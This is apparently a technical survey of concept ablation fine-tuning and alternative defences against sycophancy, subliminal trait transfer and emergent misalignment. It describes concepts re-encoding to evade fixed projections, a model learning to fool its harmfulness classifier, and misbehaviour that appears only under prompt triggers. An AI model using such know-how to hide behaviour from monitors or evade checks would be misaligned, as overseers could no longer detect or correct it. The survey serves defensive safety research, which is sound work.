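Unlike the transfer in the number experiments, this transfer occurred between model families. The teachers were Qwen models and the student was an OLMo model, and the researchers got a similar result with Tülu 3, which is based on Llama. Using a teacher from another family therefore does not protect the student here. The side effects of a vector shared by teacher and student depend on the particular model, so they cannot be the main explanation.

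Changing which examples the student saw had little effect on sycophancy. The researchers removed up to 60,000 pairs that a probe had linked to sycophancy, but this helped only slightly. Selecting the pairs that should have produced the most sycophancy made the student barely more sycophantic than a random selection did. It worked better to change which models wrote the answers. The other half of the data used answers from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing the preferred and rejected ones, and training on that half alone caused less than half of the full increase in sycophancy.

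Changing the loss helped only when the new loss did not compare chosen and rejected answers. Six other losses that make this comparison left the model at least as sycophantic as DPO did. Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO.

In the same setting, Fel and colleagues tried to keep what DPO teaches without the sycophancy. Filtering the data, lowering the reward for sycophantic answers and inoculation prompting (training with a prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then dropping the prompt) all had the same effect as lowering the learning rate: the model became less sycophantic only by learning less of everything. The reliance penalty did much better. Its gradient × input form, applied to the margin between chosen and rejected answers, kept sycophancy close to its level before DPO and preserved nearly all of the gain on six benchmarks.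 It also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering did moderately well.

The researchers suspect that the data-based methods failed because they need some visible instances of the behaviour, and the examples contain almost none. Methods that act on the activations only need a direction, which the researchers estimated from the model before DPO. This is encouraging for CAFT, since it suggests that sycophancy has a usable direction even when the data show almost no sycophancy.

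Still, their main comparison doesn't include CAFT, and other forms of the reliance penalty failed even with the same usable direction, including the shuffle form, which had worked on pictures of birds. Fel and colleagues think that gradient × input and preventative steering succeeded because they strongly change the gradient, so that the updates go only in directions that are not sycophantic. CAFT removes the gradient along the direction but doesn't reverse it, and in Grant and colleagues' experiment only reversing it worked. CAFT also changes the activations, so it may do better than removing the gradient alone, but there is no strong reason to expect it to match the gradient × input penalty.

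With DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, a developer also has to decide whether to project the direction out of the model's frozen copy, because the loss compares the model with that copy. If only the trained model has the projection, their outputs will differ before training starts, and part of the training will go into reducing that difference.

### Removing only the directions for serious harm

No developer can list every preference a teacher model might pass on, and few would want to block them all, since the point of learning from another model is to copy much of what it does. Developers can instead project out only the directions for seriously harmful traits, such as malice towards users, and accept that harmless preferences like a fondness for owls may get through.

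The list of concepts to delete is short, and it includes malice, which is known to pass through lists of numbers. Every extra deletion does some damage, so it makes sense to reserve deletions for the concepts with the highest stakes. Deleting malice should do the least damage when the student trains on data such as numbers, code and mathematics, because it has little legitimate use for a representation of malice there. It would do more damage with data that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, because the model needs that representation to learn from them.

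The method needs a usable direction for each harm. In steering-vector experiments by Blank and colleagues on 16 animals, the preferences that transferred to the student were mostly those whose vectors could steer the original model (correlation 0.75). The vectors for four animals had no steering effect, and none of the preferences for those animals transferred. If the same is true of harms, a harm without a usable direction is also less likely to transfer subliminally.

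That reassurance has limits. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation in their small models, but could no longer detect it after controlling for the strength of the teacher's own preference. A deliberate attacker could also pick a direction the developer doesn't have. Morgulis and Hewitt used their trained vectors to make students more likely to produce whole statements such as "AI is superior to humans", which teachers given only an instruction had failed to pass on. The probabilities stayed low, but a general malice direction might not cover such a specific belief. Drake and Eberstadt found that misalignment from different datasets has quite different directions, which suggests the same risk.

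The more serious objection is that developers may leave harmful preferences off the list. A developer who had worried only about malice would have missed the sycophancy in OLMo 3, which came from an ordinary training pipeline with no attacker. A model that abandons correct answers under pressure could do real damage if it advises people about medicine or money. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, give the example of a politically biased model that writes code for training other models and passes its bias on. Developers may learn that a preference is serious only after the student is in use.

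Targeting serious harms is therefore a sensible minimum when a developer trains on another model's output, particularly if the two models share a base model. It doesn't replace searching for preferences that nobody has named.

### Preferences that nobody has named

Egan and colleagues propose a way to find such preferences from changes in the weights. A single teacher generates several datasets on different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the original model on each. The skills that the copies learn should vary with the task, while a hidden preference of the teacher should leave much the same trace every time. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the matrix of variances and covariances across the copies, the estimated direction is

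û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Multiplying by S⁻¹ shrinks whatever varies between datasets. Suppose the first coordinate is the preference and the second is a skill, and four datasets give weight changes of (0.9, 2), (1.1, 2), (0.9, 6) and (1.1, 6). The average change Δ̄ is (1, 4), which points mostly along the skill coordinate. The variances are 0.01 and 4 and the covariance is zero, so S⁻¹Δ̄ is (100, 1), which points almost entirely along the preference coordinate.

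The developer then exaggerates the model's movement along û to see which behaviour changes, and removes the component if the behaviour is unwanted. Egan and colleagues report that, on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this method recovered the preferences without labels and suppressed them with almost no effect on the tasks. It isn't CAFT, because it changes the weights after training. But once developers know the preference, they could estimate a direction for it in the activations and use CAFT in later training runs.

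The formula always returns a direction, even when there is no hidden preference, and it can miss a preference that shows up strongly in some datasets and weakly in others. Egan and colleagues consider such a miss largely harmless, since a preference that transfers erratically won't reliably appear in the student. This is too optimistic, because a model that is malicious only on prompts resembling its training data, as in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, can still do serious harm.

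Another option is to limit how far the student can move at all. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty on the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the student's:

L = L_task + λ(t) · KL(original ‖ student)

The weight λ(t) stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. This requires no knowledge of the preference. Averaged over five models, the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 0.2 percentage points with the penalty and 3.0 without it when the data were numbers. With mathematical reasoning, it rose by 0.85 points instead of 3.32, and maths accuracy still rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Some results were weaker than these averages. A Llama model lost 7.3 points of its maths gain, and in a Gemma model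 the preference still rose by 4.14 points, compared with 13.32 without the penalty.

Applying the penalty early and then relaxing it worked better than a constant penalty, and applying it late worked worse. But Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged the preference over the whole of training, while a developer cares about its level at the end. A method that only delayed the preference would also score well on this average, though their plots for individual animals suggest that the method did more than delay it.

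A KL penalty also penalizes wanted and unwanted changes alike. Liu and colleagues tried KL penalties of several strengths against malicious answers. Matching the effect of their targeted penalty this way lowered accuracy on the number task by about 12 points, while the targeted penalty barely lowered it. Relaxing the KL penalty over time might have reduced that drop. If a developer can name the unwanted trait, a targeted method is probably better. Otherwise, the KL penalty is a reasonable default.

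Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Defense via Consensus* that concept ablation requires someone to describe the unwanted behaviour first. They rely instead on agreement among several teachers, assuming that datasets collected independently for the same task will share the intended skill but differ in their flaws. They fine-tune one teacher on each dataset, let the teachers jointly write new answers to the training prompts, and train a fresh student on those answers. When the teachers write an answer token by token, the simplest rule gives each possible token the lowest probability that any teacher assigns it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

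Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 0.10, one teacher raises it to 0.30, and a second teacher keeps it at 0.10. Averaging the two teachers gives 0.20. Training a student to stay close to both with a KL penalty gives either 0.20 or about 0.18, depending on the direction of the divergence, so half or nearly half of the first teacher's change remains. The minimum rule gives about 0.125 if the other tokens keep their relative proportions. A second rule changes a probability only when every teacher moves it in the same direction, so here it gives exactly 0.10.

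Narang and colleagues tested the method on two teacher models that had both learned to end their answers with a joke. One had also acquired a hidden preference for pandas from number lists, and the other a preference for eagles. The method suppressed the animal preferences, while the student model kept the jokes. The method also reduced unsafe medical advice while preserving the ability to classify what users want.

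A consensus rule depends on more teachers sharing the useful behaviour than share any one flaw, and sycophancy may break that condition. Blank and colleagues tested ten models from several families and found that the larger and more capable ones were often more sycophantic. A developer who picks several strong teachers may therefore pick ones that share a tendency to give in to the user, and the consensus rule would then pass on the sycophancy as if it were part of the skill.

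## Checking whether the behaviour is gone or only hidden

A low rate of misaligned answers after CAFT can mean that the model never learned the unwanted behaviour, or that it learned the behaviour in a form the test questions don't bring out. Even a rate of zero doesn't rule out the second possibility. Nadaf's projected models gave no misaligned answers in 2,100 attempts, but these covered only 83 distinct questions. If those questions were a random sample of everything people might ask, up to about 3.5% of questions could still bring out misalignment (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

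The behaviour can survive because the concept moves elsewhere in the activations, training compensates for the intervention, or the behaviour now needs a particular cue in the prompt. These failures produce different evidence, so a developer has to test for each.

### How a concept returns under a fixed projection

Fel and colleagues study re-encoding, a concept's return in a form that the chosen direction no longer captures, in a model small enough to solve by hand. Each input x contains useful features and one unwanted feature u. A matrix W turns the input into an activation, a fixed projection P removes the direction along which W writes u at the start, and a vector w reads the result:

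ŷ = w · PWx

Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output ŷ, and let E stand for the average over the training data. Gradient descent then changes the weights in proportion to

w: −PW E[δx]

W: −(Pw) E[δx]ᵀ

Both changes are perpendicular to the removed direction, so the old encoding of u doesn't change. But the column of W that multiplies u changes by −(Pw) E[δu]. If u would help reduce the error, W starts to encode it along Pw, a direction that the projection doesn't remove and that already affects the output through w.

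For example, let the correct output be c + 0.5u, where c and u are independent and each has variance 1. At the start, W writes c along (1, 0) and u along (0, 1), and w = (1, 0.5), so the model fits the data exactly. The projection then deletes the second coordinate, which reduces the output to c. The error δ is −0.5u, so E[δu] is −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the column for u from (0, 1) to (0.05, 1), and the output becomes c + 0.05u. Further steps bring the output close to c + 0.5u again, with the projection still in place.

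When the developer switches the projection off, the old encoding adds to the new one, and the output is close to c + u. The model then relies on u about twice as much as it did originally. Re-encoding can therefore make a model worse than it was before training, even though the projection worked as intended.

The concept returns only while E[δu] differs from zero, that is, while it would help to fit the data. This supports the earlier argument that CAFT should be weakest where the data cannot be fitted without the unwanted concept. With insecure code, as the model learns to write the flaws directly, there is less error that malice could help reduce, so the push to rebuild malice fades. But that push begins at the first training step, before the model has learned an alternative, so some re-encoding may happen even when the data can be fitted without the concept.

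In a network with residual connections, training pushes every layer before the projection equally to rebuild the concept. Fel and colleagues also show that only the last of these layers is guaranteed to keep writing the same amount along the removed direction. Earlier layers can change what they write there because the layers in between transform their output. These changes don't affect the layers after the projection during training, but they can matter once the projection is turned off.

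### Why refitting the projection can do harm

Since the concept can move, the directions can be recalculated during training. This helped on the bird pictures, where Fel and colleagues used the new direction in a penalty on the model's reliance on the background. Projecting out the new direction, however, can also remove something useful if the returning concept shares that direction. In the example above, u reappears along the first coordinate, which also carries c, so deleting that coordinate would delete both.

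Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with one nonlinear block before the projection and one after it. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. When they kept the projection fixed and fitted a new one only at the end, accuracy fell to just under 65.2%, so the new projection removed mostly the unwanted feature. Over a long run, the useful and unwanted directions slowly moved apart.

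Refitting every 20, 50 or 100 steps targeted the concept when it had only begun to return and still overlapped with the useful features. Accuracy after a new projection then fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

With refitting every 10 steps or fewer, accuracy instead stayed at 80% after a new projection. This means the network was still using the unwanted feature, though it could be mistaken for success. A linear classifier could barely predict the feature (R² of at most 0.014, where 1 is perfect prediction), but a nonlinear one predicted it almost perfectly (R² of 0.99). The experiment used one random seed, so the exact thresholds may not carry over to other networks.

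The nonlinear form arises because a ReLU unit can pass or block one feature depending on the value of another. Suppose the unit receives a + b, where a is a useful feature equal to 2 or −2 and b is the unwanted feature, equal to 1 or −1. When a is 2, the output is 3 or 1, depending on b. When a is −2, the output is zero whatever b is. On average, the output contains 0.5b, which a linear projection can remove. This leaves 0.5b when a is positive and −0.5b when a is negative. The remainder is uncorrelated with b, but a later layer can recover b from it if it also has access to the sign of a.

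The nonlinear encoding was present before any refitting. Frequent refitting kept deleting the linear encoding, so the later block had to learn to read the nonlinear one. When Fel and colleagues removed the later block, a nonlinear classifier could still recover the feature (R² of 0.93), but the network's accuracy fell to 50%. Information can therefore remain in the activations without the model being able to use it, though a language model probably has enough later layers to learn to use it.

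For CAFT, it seems safer to keep the directions fixed during a run and check at the end whether the concept has moved to new directions. If it has, the developer can start again from the original model and project out both the old and the new directions, though this deletes more of the activations.

### Five levels of monitoring

A detector can fail to find a concept because the concept is gone or because it has moved. Fel and colleagues distinguish these cases by changing one part of the original detector at a time.

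| Level | Detector | What it can find if the previous levels fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original direction at the original layer | The concept in its original place |
| 2 | A new linear classifier at the same layer | The concept along a new direction |
| 3 | A nonlinear classifier at the same layer | The concept in a nonlinear code |
| 4 | A classifier at another layer | A form that other layers have decoded |
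| 5 | A separate model that reads the text | The concept in the input or output |

Level 5 doesn't show what the trained model represents internally. If levels 1 to 3 all fail to detect the concept, it has probably gone from that layer, as the background did under some of the penalties on the bird pictures. Fel and colleagues warn that a model could also spread a concept over several layers or token positions, or encode it in more complicated combinations of features, which might need other detectors.

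In their language-model experiments, level 2 was usually enough. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B to give fewer harmful answers by penalising the score of a harmfulness classifier applied to the model's activations. When the gradient could pass through the classifier, the original classifier's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, while a new linear classifier reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates on Mistral, the original classifier's AUC was 0.30, so it tended to rate harmful answers as safer than safe ones, but new linear classifiers still reached at least 0.83. A nonlinear classifier's AUC was only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a linear one's, about the same gap as in a model trained without the penalty, so there was little sign that the model had switched to encoding harmfulness nonlinearly.

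When the researchers used the classifier's score only as a reward, with no gradient through it, the original classifier kept an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86. CAFT falls between these two cases because the gradient passes through the projection, but the loss doesn't reward a low detector score. Any pressure to move the concept therefore comes only from the task, which is some reason to expect less re-encoding than under the penalty. However, nobody seems to have run these five levels on a language model trained with CAFT.

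The angle between the old and new directions is a poor substitute for these tests. In one Mistral run, the mean-difference direction for harmfulness turned by about 50 degrees, yet the original classifier still had an AUC of 0.84. The direction that best separates two groups can keep separating them even when the difference between their averages changes.

Testing CAFT this way also needs a baseline. An untouched model may already represent malice in several directions, so a new classifier might detect it in the activations left after the projection, even before training starts. The concept has been re-encoded only if it is easier to detect there after training than before. Even then, the model may not use it. To find out, the developer can project out the newly found direction in the finished model and see whether its behaviour changes.

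Training for longer is another useful check because re-encoding takes time. According to Nadaf, Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu found in 2026 that a penalty on misalignment features stopped working during a second pass through the data. Nadaf's projection still worked after two passes, with 0.024% of answers misaligned, compared with 25.3% after ordinary training. The rate was zero at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through a single pass. He measured these rates with the projection off, so both old and rebuilt encodings could have affected the answers. This is fairly good evidence against re-encoding in that experiment, but the model had also stopped showing the narrow behaviour, so the training may not have taught it much.

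### When training compensates

Steering a model away from the unwanted concept during training can make the behaviour worse. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction while fully fine-tuning it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering with random vectors of the same size left it at or below 24%. The increase appeared with three different training seeds, so it is unlikely to be a fluke of one run.

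According to Nadaf, their explanation is that subtracting the vector makes the persona component negative and gives training something to compensate for. If h is an activation and v is the persona direction, this kind of steering computes

h′ = h − αv

with the same α for every activation. The derivative of h′ with respect to h is the identity matrix, so the gradient passes through unchanged. If the training data favour a certain amount of v, training can teach earlier layers to produce more of it until the amount left after subtraction is right. When the developer stops subtracting, the model has too much.

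Suppose the original model's activations have a component of −1 along v, and the later layers fit the training data best when they receive a component of 3. The results below assume that training adjusts only the earlier layers and does so perfectly.

| Intervention during training | Component the later layers receive | Component after the intervention stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Subtract 2 | 3 | 5 |
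| Add 2 (preventative steering) | 3 | 1 |
| Project out v | 0 | −1 |

Real training also changes the later layers, so compensation would rarely be this complete. But the example shows why subtracting a trait can backfire while adding it protects the model. It is also consistent with another of Drake and Eberstadt's findings, that steering towards the persona during training did not cause broad misalignment, although adding the same direction to a model in use did cause misalignment.

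Projection also blocks the gradient along v, so training does not directly push the model to produce more of v. The steering result is therefore not evidence that CAFT would backfire in the same way.

It does show that the bad medical data pushed the model strongly towards the persona. Projection blocks the most direct response to that push but leaves the data unchanged, so training may rebuild the concept in other directions. Running projection and steering on the same model and data would show whether this happens. Nadaf's success with risky financial advice suggests that training doesn't always rebuild the concept, but he used a larger model and LoRA.

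One variant of CAFT is more exposed to this problem. In the "changed activations only" experiment described earlier, the gradient along v still reaches earlier layers. Training can keep pushing those layers to produce more v, because the extra v never changes what later layers receive. This may be why the variant failed in one of the two models tested. A programmer could also create this variant by accident.

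Compensation should be easy to detect. If the finished model had compensated for the intervention, its activations with the intervention off would have a larger component along v than those of a model trained normally on the same data. It would also be more misaligned with the intervention off than on.

### Behaviour that needs a trigger

A model may behave well on ordinary questions but badly when the prompt resembles its training data, as GPT-4.1 did after Dubiński and colleagues trained it on the teaching version of the insecure code. They described the general problem as common interventions hiding emergent misalignment behind triggers in the context.

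There seems to be no published test of CAFT against such triggers. CAFT doesn't add a special instruction to the training prompts, so it doesn't create the most obvious kind of trigger. But the training examples still share a format, and a model could learn to be harmful only on prompts in that format. This would be hard to notice with the usual test questions, since researchers choose them to differ from the training data.

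The removed direction could also act as a trigger. During CAFT, the later layers receive no variation along that direction. When the model is in use, a system prompt that describes a reckless speaker could bring the component back, and the later layers would probably respond to it much as they did before fine-tuning. Most models can play a reckless character when asked, so this response alone would not show that CAFT had hidden anything. A more useful test compares the CAFT model with the original model given the same prompt. If the CAFT model behaves much worse, fine-tuning has probably taught it something that the prompt brings out.

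Nadaf edited a model's weights, then tested whether an inoculation-style instruction in the prompt would trigger the behaviour again. The model shifted towards misaligned answers. He reports in the main text that the shift crossed his threshold for the behaviour's return, but in the appendix that it did not. He also doesn't report how the unedited model responded to the same instruction, so the result is weak evidence that the edit had only hidden the behaviour.

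### Editing the weights after training

Nadaf tried three ways of deleting an unwanted concept from a model's weights after the model had learned it, and none removed misalignment selectively.

One edit took a direction for being a misaligned assistant, removed the part that overlapped with depicting bad characters, and deleted the rest from the model. This reduced the model's ability to depict bad characters more than it reduced misalignment, though the difference could have been due to chance. Another edit subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of three misaligned models. That component made up only about 0.3% of the change, and removing it did not reduce misalignment more than it reduced the narrow behaviour.

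For the third edit, Nadaf took the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning, and projected the persona subspace out of six matrices that write to the residual stream, two at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. He then measured how much of the persona he had to add to the activations to produce misalignment:

h ← h + αsv

Here s is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so α = 0.15 means a shift of 15% of that length. He scored each dose by the log-probability the model assigned to a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one, using 75 prompts. He counted misalignment as having returned once this difference was 4 nats (natural-log units) above its value at zero dose. If the edit had removed the disposition, it should have taken a larger dose to bring misalignment back, or each increase in dose should have had less effect.

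| Model and added vector | Dose at which misalignment returned | Rise in nats per unit of dose |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, persona | 0.15 | 62.9 |
| Edited model, persona | 0.15 | 76.4 |
| Edited model, random vector | Never within the tested range | 1.1 |

The edited model needed the same dose as the original and responded slightly more strongly. Nadaf then extracted the persona direction again from the edited model, and about 97% of it lay inside the subspace he had cleared.

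Nadaf did no training after the edit, so the direction could not have grown back. He notes that the 97% describes what is still readable in the activations. The edit changed only six matrices, and the model's other layers write to the same residual stream, so they could still supply the persona.

The unchanged dose is also not very surprising. The edit limited what six matrices could write, but the test added the persona directly to the activations, and the later layers still responded to it as before. The test does show that the edit left the model just as easy to push into misalignment. However, Nadaf based this on the probabilities of fixed answers and did not let the edited model write its own. All three edits also relied on directions found in activations, and he did not try deleting the weight directions that his misaligned models had written to.

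None of this counts as a failure of CAFT, which acts during training. The dose test could still be useful for CAFT, but with a different standard for success. CAFT is supposed to leave the model's response to the persona direction roughly unchanged, so a successful CAFT model should need about the same dose as the original. If it needs much less, training has probably left it closer to misalignment than its ordinary answers suggest.

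### A checklist

These tests start with behaviour, because a clear failure there makes the more laborious tests of the activations unnecessary.

1. **Check the training run.** Confirm that the projection ran and that the gradient passed through it. Train one comparison model normally and another with a random subspace removed. The random subspace should carry about as much of the activations as the chosen one.
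2. **Test with the projection off.** Measure broad misalignment and the narrow task with separate scores. If the model has not learned the narrow task, low misalignment may only mean that training had little effect.
3. **Repeat with the projection on.** If the model is misaligned even then, it can express the concept through other directions. If it performs the narrow task only then, what it learned depends on the deletion.
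4. **Train for longer.** Repeat the behavioural tests at several points in training and after another pass through the data.
5. **Try triggers.** Add the format and wording of the training prompts to unrelated questions, then try system prompts that invite bad behaviour. Give the same prompts to the original model and to the one trained normally.
6. **Measure the removed direction.** With the projection off, compare the component along it in the CAFT model, the original and the normally trained model. An unusually large component suggests compensation.
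7. **Look for the concept elsewhere.** With the projection on, train new linear classifiers and then nonlinear ones, and compare their accuracy with what they achieve on the original model under the same projection. If the concept has become easier to read, project out the new direction and test the behaviour again.
8. **Add the concept back in small doses.** Compare the dose that produces misalignment with the dose the original model needs, and use a random vector as a control.
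9. **Check what else the model has lost.** Ask it to write a convincing villain and to recognise harmful advice. When Nadaf stopped weight updates from writing to a subspace that his misaligned models shared, the model's preference for convincing bad-character text over a refusal fell from 9.31 to 3.50 nats, while the same restriction on a random subspace left it at 9.56.

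## Choosing between ablation and other ways of shaping training

CAFT is one of several methods for keeping fine-tuning from teaching a model an unwanted concept. The others act on the training data, the prompt, the reward or the activations, and most are easier to set up. In the few comparisons that include ablation, it reduced the unwanted behaviour, but another method usually did better. The case for ablation is stronger when the concept is a cue that the task doesn't need.

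### Explaining the concept away

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, argue that these methods all do the same job. They start from training that maximises a reward r while a penalty of strength β keeps the model close to its starting point π₀. The ideal result gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the reward combines several independent concepts, and cᵢ(x, y) scores how strongly the answer expresses concept i, then

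log π*(y | x) = log π₀(y | x) + (1/β) Σᵢ log cᵢ(x, y) + a constant for each prompt

One term in the sum belongs to the unwanted concept. If something else accounts for that term during training, training does not push the model to learn the concept. Bhalla and colleagues call this explaining the concept away.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give a flattering answer or a plain one, but four out of five training answers are flattering. Ordinary training raises the probability of flattery to 80%. If a temporary prompt makes the model flatter users 80% of the time, the model fits the data without changing, and the probability returns to 50% when the developer removes the prompt. If a weaker prompt raises the odds of flattery to only 2 to 1, training doubles them to 4 to 1 to match the data. That doubling remains after the developer removes the prompt, so the model flatters users about 67%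 of the time.

Bhalla and colleagues also count CAFT as a method of this kind, but it fits only loosely. Explaining a concept away reduces the pressure to learn it. Ablating the flattery direction doesn't make flattering answers any more likely, unless zeroing happens to act as steering, so the data still push the model towards flattery. Ablation blocks only one way of producing it, and the model may learn another during training.

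### How the alternatives work

**Data filtering** deletes the examples, or the individual tokens, that express the concept. It works best when the concept appears in short, identifiable passages. When Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in 5% of a training set, token filtering was less reliable than the other methods for diffuse traits such as overconfidence. Filtering doesn't help with insecure code, because every example contains the flaw and removing them all would leave nothing to train on.

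**Mixing in ordinary data** adds well-behaved answers on other subjects. Becoming generally malicious would raise the loss on these answers, so training favours keeping the bad behaviour within the narrow task. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, choose the added answers by comparing an aligned model with several misaligned ones. Each candidate gets the score

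s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

where L is the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. If the aligned model has a loss of 1.0 on an answer and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. With losses of 4.0 and 4.5, it is only about 0.12. High-scoring answers are therefore those that a misaligned model would fit especially badly. Many of them turned out to be refusals, which made the trained models less coherent, so the researchers removed refusals before training.

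**Inoculation prompting** asks the model to show the unwanted trait during training only. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found that training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings while preserving the narrow behaviour being trained. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) point out that the method is simpler than changing activations because it only requires editing prompts. But the model has to be able to show the trait when asked.

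**Preventative steering** does the same job with a vector, and **inoculation adapters** do it with a small set of extra weights. Riché, Tan and colleagues (*Inoculation Adapters*, 2026) first train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They freeze this adapter, keep it attached while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first. The model only has to be able to learn the trait, so this also works for behaviour that the original model refuses or cannot perform.

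**KL regularisation** penalises wanted and unwanted changes alike, so it matters which text the developer applies it to. Kaczér and colleagues apply the penalty to the fine-tuning data, so it directly hinders learning the task. Riché and colleagues apply it to neutral conversations, which leaves the model freer to change on the task but discourages it from carrying what it learned over to other contexts.

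A developer can also stop training early, before broad misalignment develops. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) recommends this as a baseline that needs no engineering for each model. The paper says CAFT, by contrast, needs a sparse autoencoder and human interpretation for every model, but this is true only of the version of CAFT that uses sparse-autoencoder features.

### Comparisons without ablation

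Kaczér and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. They measured misaligned answers to both general questions and questions in the training domain. The table gives simple averages over the four datasets.

| Training | Broad, 7B model | Narrow, 7B model | Broad, 32B model | Narrow, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
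| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| 5% ordinary data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 41.2% |
| 5% ordinary data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

The researchers prefer selected data because it removed most of the broad misalignment and left the narrow behaviour nearly intact. Steering reduced broad misalignment further but also removed much of the narrow behaviour. In the larger model, narrow misalignment after medical training fell from 64.3% to 3.2%.

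The evidence that selecting the data helps is weaker than the evidence that adding data helps. In the larger model, random data did better than selected data on two of the four datasets, though selected data did much better when the researchers increased the amount added to 50%. Each figure comes from a single run.

Tests on three harmless tasks showed other drawbacks. In one, the model had to do algebra with the meanings of the operators swapped. It reached 30 to 38% accuracy on the swapped versions with ordinary training, but stayed at 0 to 1% with the KL penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model probably knew little of, so the penalty may mainly be a problem when the correct answer contradicts what the model already does.

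The third task used reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for answers it writes itself. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the evil vector added at a strength of 5, accuracy fell to 38.3%. Inoculation prompting and mixed-in data did no harm. Steering probably failed because it changes the answers the model writes and then learns from. CAFT would also change those answers, but removing malice should interfere less with mathematics than adding it.

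Bhalla and colleagues tested the methods on Dolci, a public preference dataset that makes models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Subtracting a concept score from the reward,

r′ = r − λs

was the only method that fairly consistently improved refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Steering the preferred answers weakened the model's later response to the refusal vector, and steering the rejected answers worked better.

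They also found that targeting one formatting habit, such as bold text, changed others, such as tables and emoji. Their equation assumes that concepts are independent, which these habits are not. Using sparse-autoencoder features changed the other habits less but also removed less of the target habit. CAFT probably faces the same trade-off when it removes one of several related concepts.

### Comparisons with ablation

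Drake and Eberstadt tested both inoculation and their version of CAFT on insecure code. Their inoculation prompt presented the flawed code as a legitimate security exercise. They report that inoculation reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0%, while ablation reduced it to 1.6%. Inoculation also raised the share of coherent code from 65% to 87%. When they started from the base model instead, inoculation reduced misalignment from 4.3% to 1.0%.

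Inoculation also reduced the share of that code with security holes from about 28% to about 10%, so the model lost much of the narrow skill, at least without the prompt. It may have learned to write flawed code mainly when a prompt calls it an exercise. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that ablation retained the skill, because removing a random direction instead gave a similar rate, but both rates were well below 28%. The result favours inoculation, but it isn't conclusive because each method had only one training run.

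Riché and colleagues ran a much broader comparison, with nine setups and models from five families. Each dataset combined a trait to keep with a trait to suppress. In one, the answers were in French and gave dangerous advice about extreme sports, and the model was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. This is a better test than checking whether a model still gives bad medical advice on medical questions, because a method that stops the model from generalising would also suppress the French.

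On average, inoculation adapters gave the best trade-off between suppressing one trait and keeping the other, followed by inoculation prompting and preventative steering. CAFT and the KL penalty did worse. The confidence intervals were too wide to show how large the differences are. The comparison also put CAFT at a disadvantage, because the researchers reported only one result for it but the best of several variants for the KL penalty throughout, and for inoculation prompting and steering on emergent misalignment.

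The training data may also explain where CAFT ranks in the comparison. The answers in that data show the unwanted trait, and CAFT should be weakest on data of that kind. The comparison is therefore less informative about tasks like insecure code.

In three setups, a prompt could not reliably bring out the unwanted trait. One involved hate speech that a safety-trained model refused to write, and another involved a cipher the model had not learned. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these setups, and CAFT did slightly better. Preventative steering worked in two of the three, and the adapters worked in all three. GRASP, the gradient filter described earlier, also reduced misalignment more than CAFT did.

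### Triggers and side effects

Inoculation prompting has stronger evidence from realistic training than the other methods here. Dubiński and colleagues cite a study that found it reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% during reinforcement learning and that recommends it for production training. They note that KL penalties and preventative steering are uncommon in production.

Its main weakness is that the prompt can become a trigger for the unwanted behavior. In a small experiment that Dubiński and colleagues describe, the prompts that best prevented misalignment in normal use also brought it back most strongly when they reappeared. Riché and colleagues found that even prompts that negated the original instruction or shared its keywords could act as triggers. Plain inoculation adapters left fewer and much weaker triggers.

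Researchers are trying to limit the damage. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests whether further training can make an inoculated model behave the same with and without the prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) ties the trait to a password. It also pairs wrong passwords with examples that don't show the trait, so that the model learns to ignore wrong passwords.

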